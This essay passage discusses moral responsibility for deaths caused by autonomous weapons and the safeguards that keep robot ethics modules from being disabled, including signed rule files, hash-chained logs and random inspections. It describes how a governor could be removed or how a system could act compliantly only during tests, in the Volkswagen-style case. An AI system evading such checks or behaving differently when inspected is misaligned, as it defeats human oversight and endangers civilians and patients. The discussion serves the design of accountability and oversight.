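In the convoy scenario, the governor may permit a bomb that kills the people in a taxi. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* describes the objection that nobody could be punished for such deaths, because no programmer, commander or machine would be morally responsible. It credits the fullest version of this objection to Sparrow's article "Killer Robots". Arkin and colleagues reply that people can explicitly accept responsibility when they write the constraints, authorise the mission or override a refusal. They add that it would be naive to expect the advisor to solve every case.

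Because Arkin's governor divides the decision into recorded steps, investigators could often trace a wrongful death to a particular human decision:

| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it | What investigators should check |
|---|---|---|
| The target's importance was overrated | The commander who rated it | The rating and the reasons for it |
| The damage limit was too high | Whoever approved the limits | The approved table |
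| The logical form didn't match the law | The developer and the lawyer who checked it | The constraint record |
| The map omitted a hospital | The staff who maintained the map | The date and source of the data |
| Two people overrode a refusal | Both of them | The override report |
| The software mistook civilians for combatants | Perhaps nobody on the day | Test results and the sensor images |

The last row is the hardest. In 2004 Matthias described a "responsibility gap": when a machine learns, its operator can't predict what it will do and so can't fairly be blamed for it. Arkin and colleagues answer that their ethical components don't use neural networks or similar methods, and that the rules never change during a mission. That answer covers the rules, but it doesn't cover target recognition, which now usually depends on machine learning, or governors built on language models.

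Testing can narrow the responsibility gap. If a commander knew that the software mistook 5% of civilians for combatants and used it in a crowded town anyway, he is responsible for accepting that risk. If the developer concealed the error rate, the developer is responsible. Responsibility is harder to assign when everyone tested honestly, the known risk was acceptable and the software still made a rare mistake. Matthias compares such a case to an earthquake that destroys a properly built house.

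The operator could be unfairly blamed after a disaster because his typed name would be the easiest to find, even though he didn't write the constraints or train the classifier. His acceptance of responsibility should cover only what he could reasonably check, such as whether the mission's orders suited the place. In 2019, according to Breaking Defense, a Pentagon advisory board recommended that humans "remain responsible for the development, deployment, use, and outcomes" of military AI, but the principle as quoted doesn't specify which humans.

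Some critics think that tracing responsibility afterwards isn't enough. A post on a University of Oxford politics blog objects that a governor separates killing from human judgement, whereas a drone pilot's judgement is connected to the consequences of his actions. The philosopher Nathan Wood, however, argues that weapons can be permissible even if they select and attack targets without supervision. People exercise judgement about types of situation when they write a governor's rules, but nobody has to decide that the particular people in a targeted taxi may die.

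For civilian robots, insurance can solve the financial part of the problem. Matthias suggested to Reisener and Lehr that some of the value a self-driving car produces could pay for insurance, and that the law could hold the car liable as it does a company. A patient injured by a care robot could then receive compensation without proving which programmer was careless. But Matthias doesn't expect machines to meet the conditions for criminal guilt any time soon.

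### Restraining an owner who wants the module off

The right safeguard depends on who wants to change the rules. In Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), Winfield worries about dishonest manufacturers, users who choose bad settings, and hackers. To prevent bad settings, he recommends that neither users nor support engineers be able to adjust the ethical rules. This would rule out the adjustable "character" of the home medicine assistant. It would also prevent staff at the rehabilitation centre from correcting a faulty rule while the robot is running. A better compromise might be to let a nurse propose a change and require a second qualified person to approve it.

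Authentication helps against hackers. The developer signs the rules file with a secret key, and the robot checks the signature before loading the rules, so an intruder without the key can't install altered ones. Vanderelst and Winfield suggest having the robot check its rules with a secure server. In their 2016 paper, a robot that fails the check shuts down. In Winfield's 2018 article, it keeps working without its explicit ethics. That would be a poor choice for an armed drone, because anyone who could make the check fail could remove the governor. A drone that fails the check should lose the ability to fire. A care robot should probably keep using the last rules that passed, because shutting down could leave a patient without help.

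None of this restrains an owner who holds the secret key or can replace the software that checks signatures. Tamper-evident logs can at least expose what the owner did. Each log entry eₙ gets a digital fingerprint hₙ, which the software calculates from the entry and the previous fingerprint:

hₙ = H(eₙ, hₙ₋₁).

If someone alters an old log entry, every later fingerprint changes. The owner could recalculate them all, so an outside body has to receive the latest fingerprint regularly. The governor should also write an entry every few seconds, even when nothing happens. Otherwise, the log from a drone whose governor was off would look like one from a quiet flight.

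Inspectors also need access to the machines in use. Winfield cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015, in which diesel cars detected official tests and reduced their emissions only during them. A manufacturer could likewise show inspectors a compliant governor and sell a different one. Inspectors could guard against this by picking robots at random from those in service, comparing their software with the approved version and running unannounced tests. Matthias would have independent third parties design the governor, since he thinks the military has no interest in making it work.

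An owner will accept such inspections only if the law requires them or a customer insists. Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that preventing unethical robots is "beyond the scope of engineering" and needs regulation and legislation, and that responsibility always rests with human beings. By 2018 Winfield had come to doubt whether safety-critical robots such as driverless cars should make ethical decisions at all, even under strong governance.

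A government can enforce such a law against a company that sells care robots by banning sales or ordering a recall. Enforcing one against an army is much harder, because the state that would have to punish the violation is the one that ordered it. Other states could demand inspections only under a treaty, and the current talks have not produced one.
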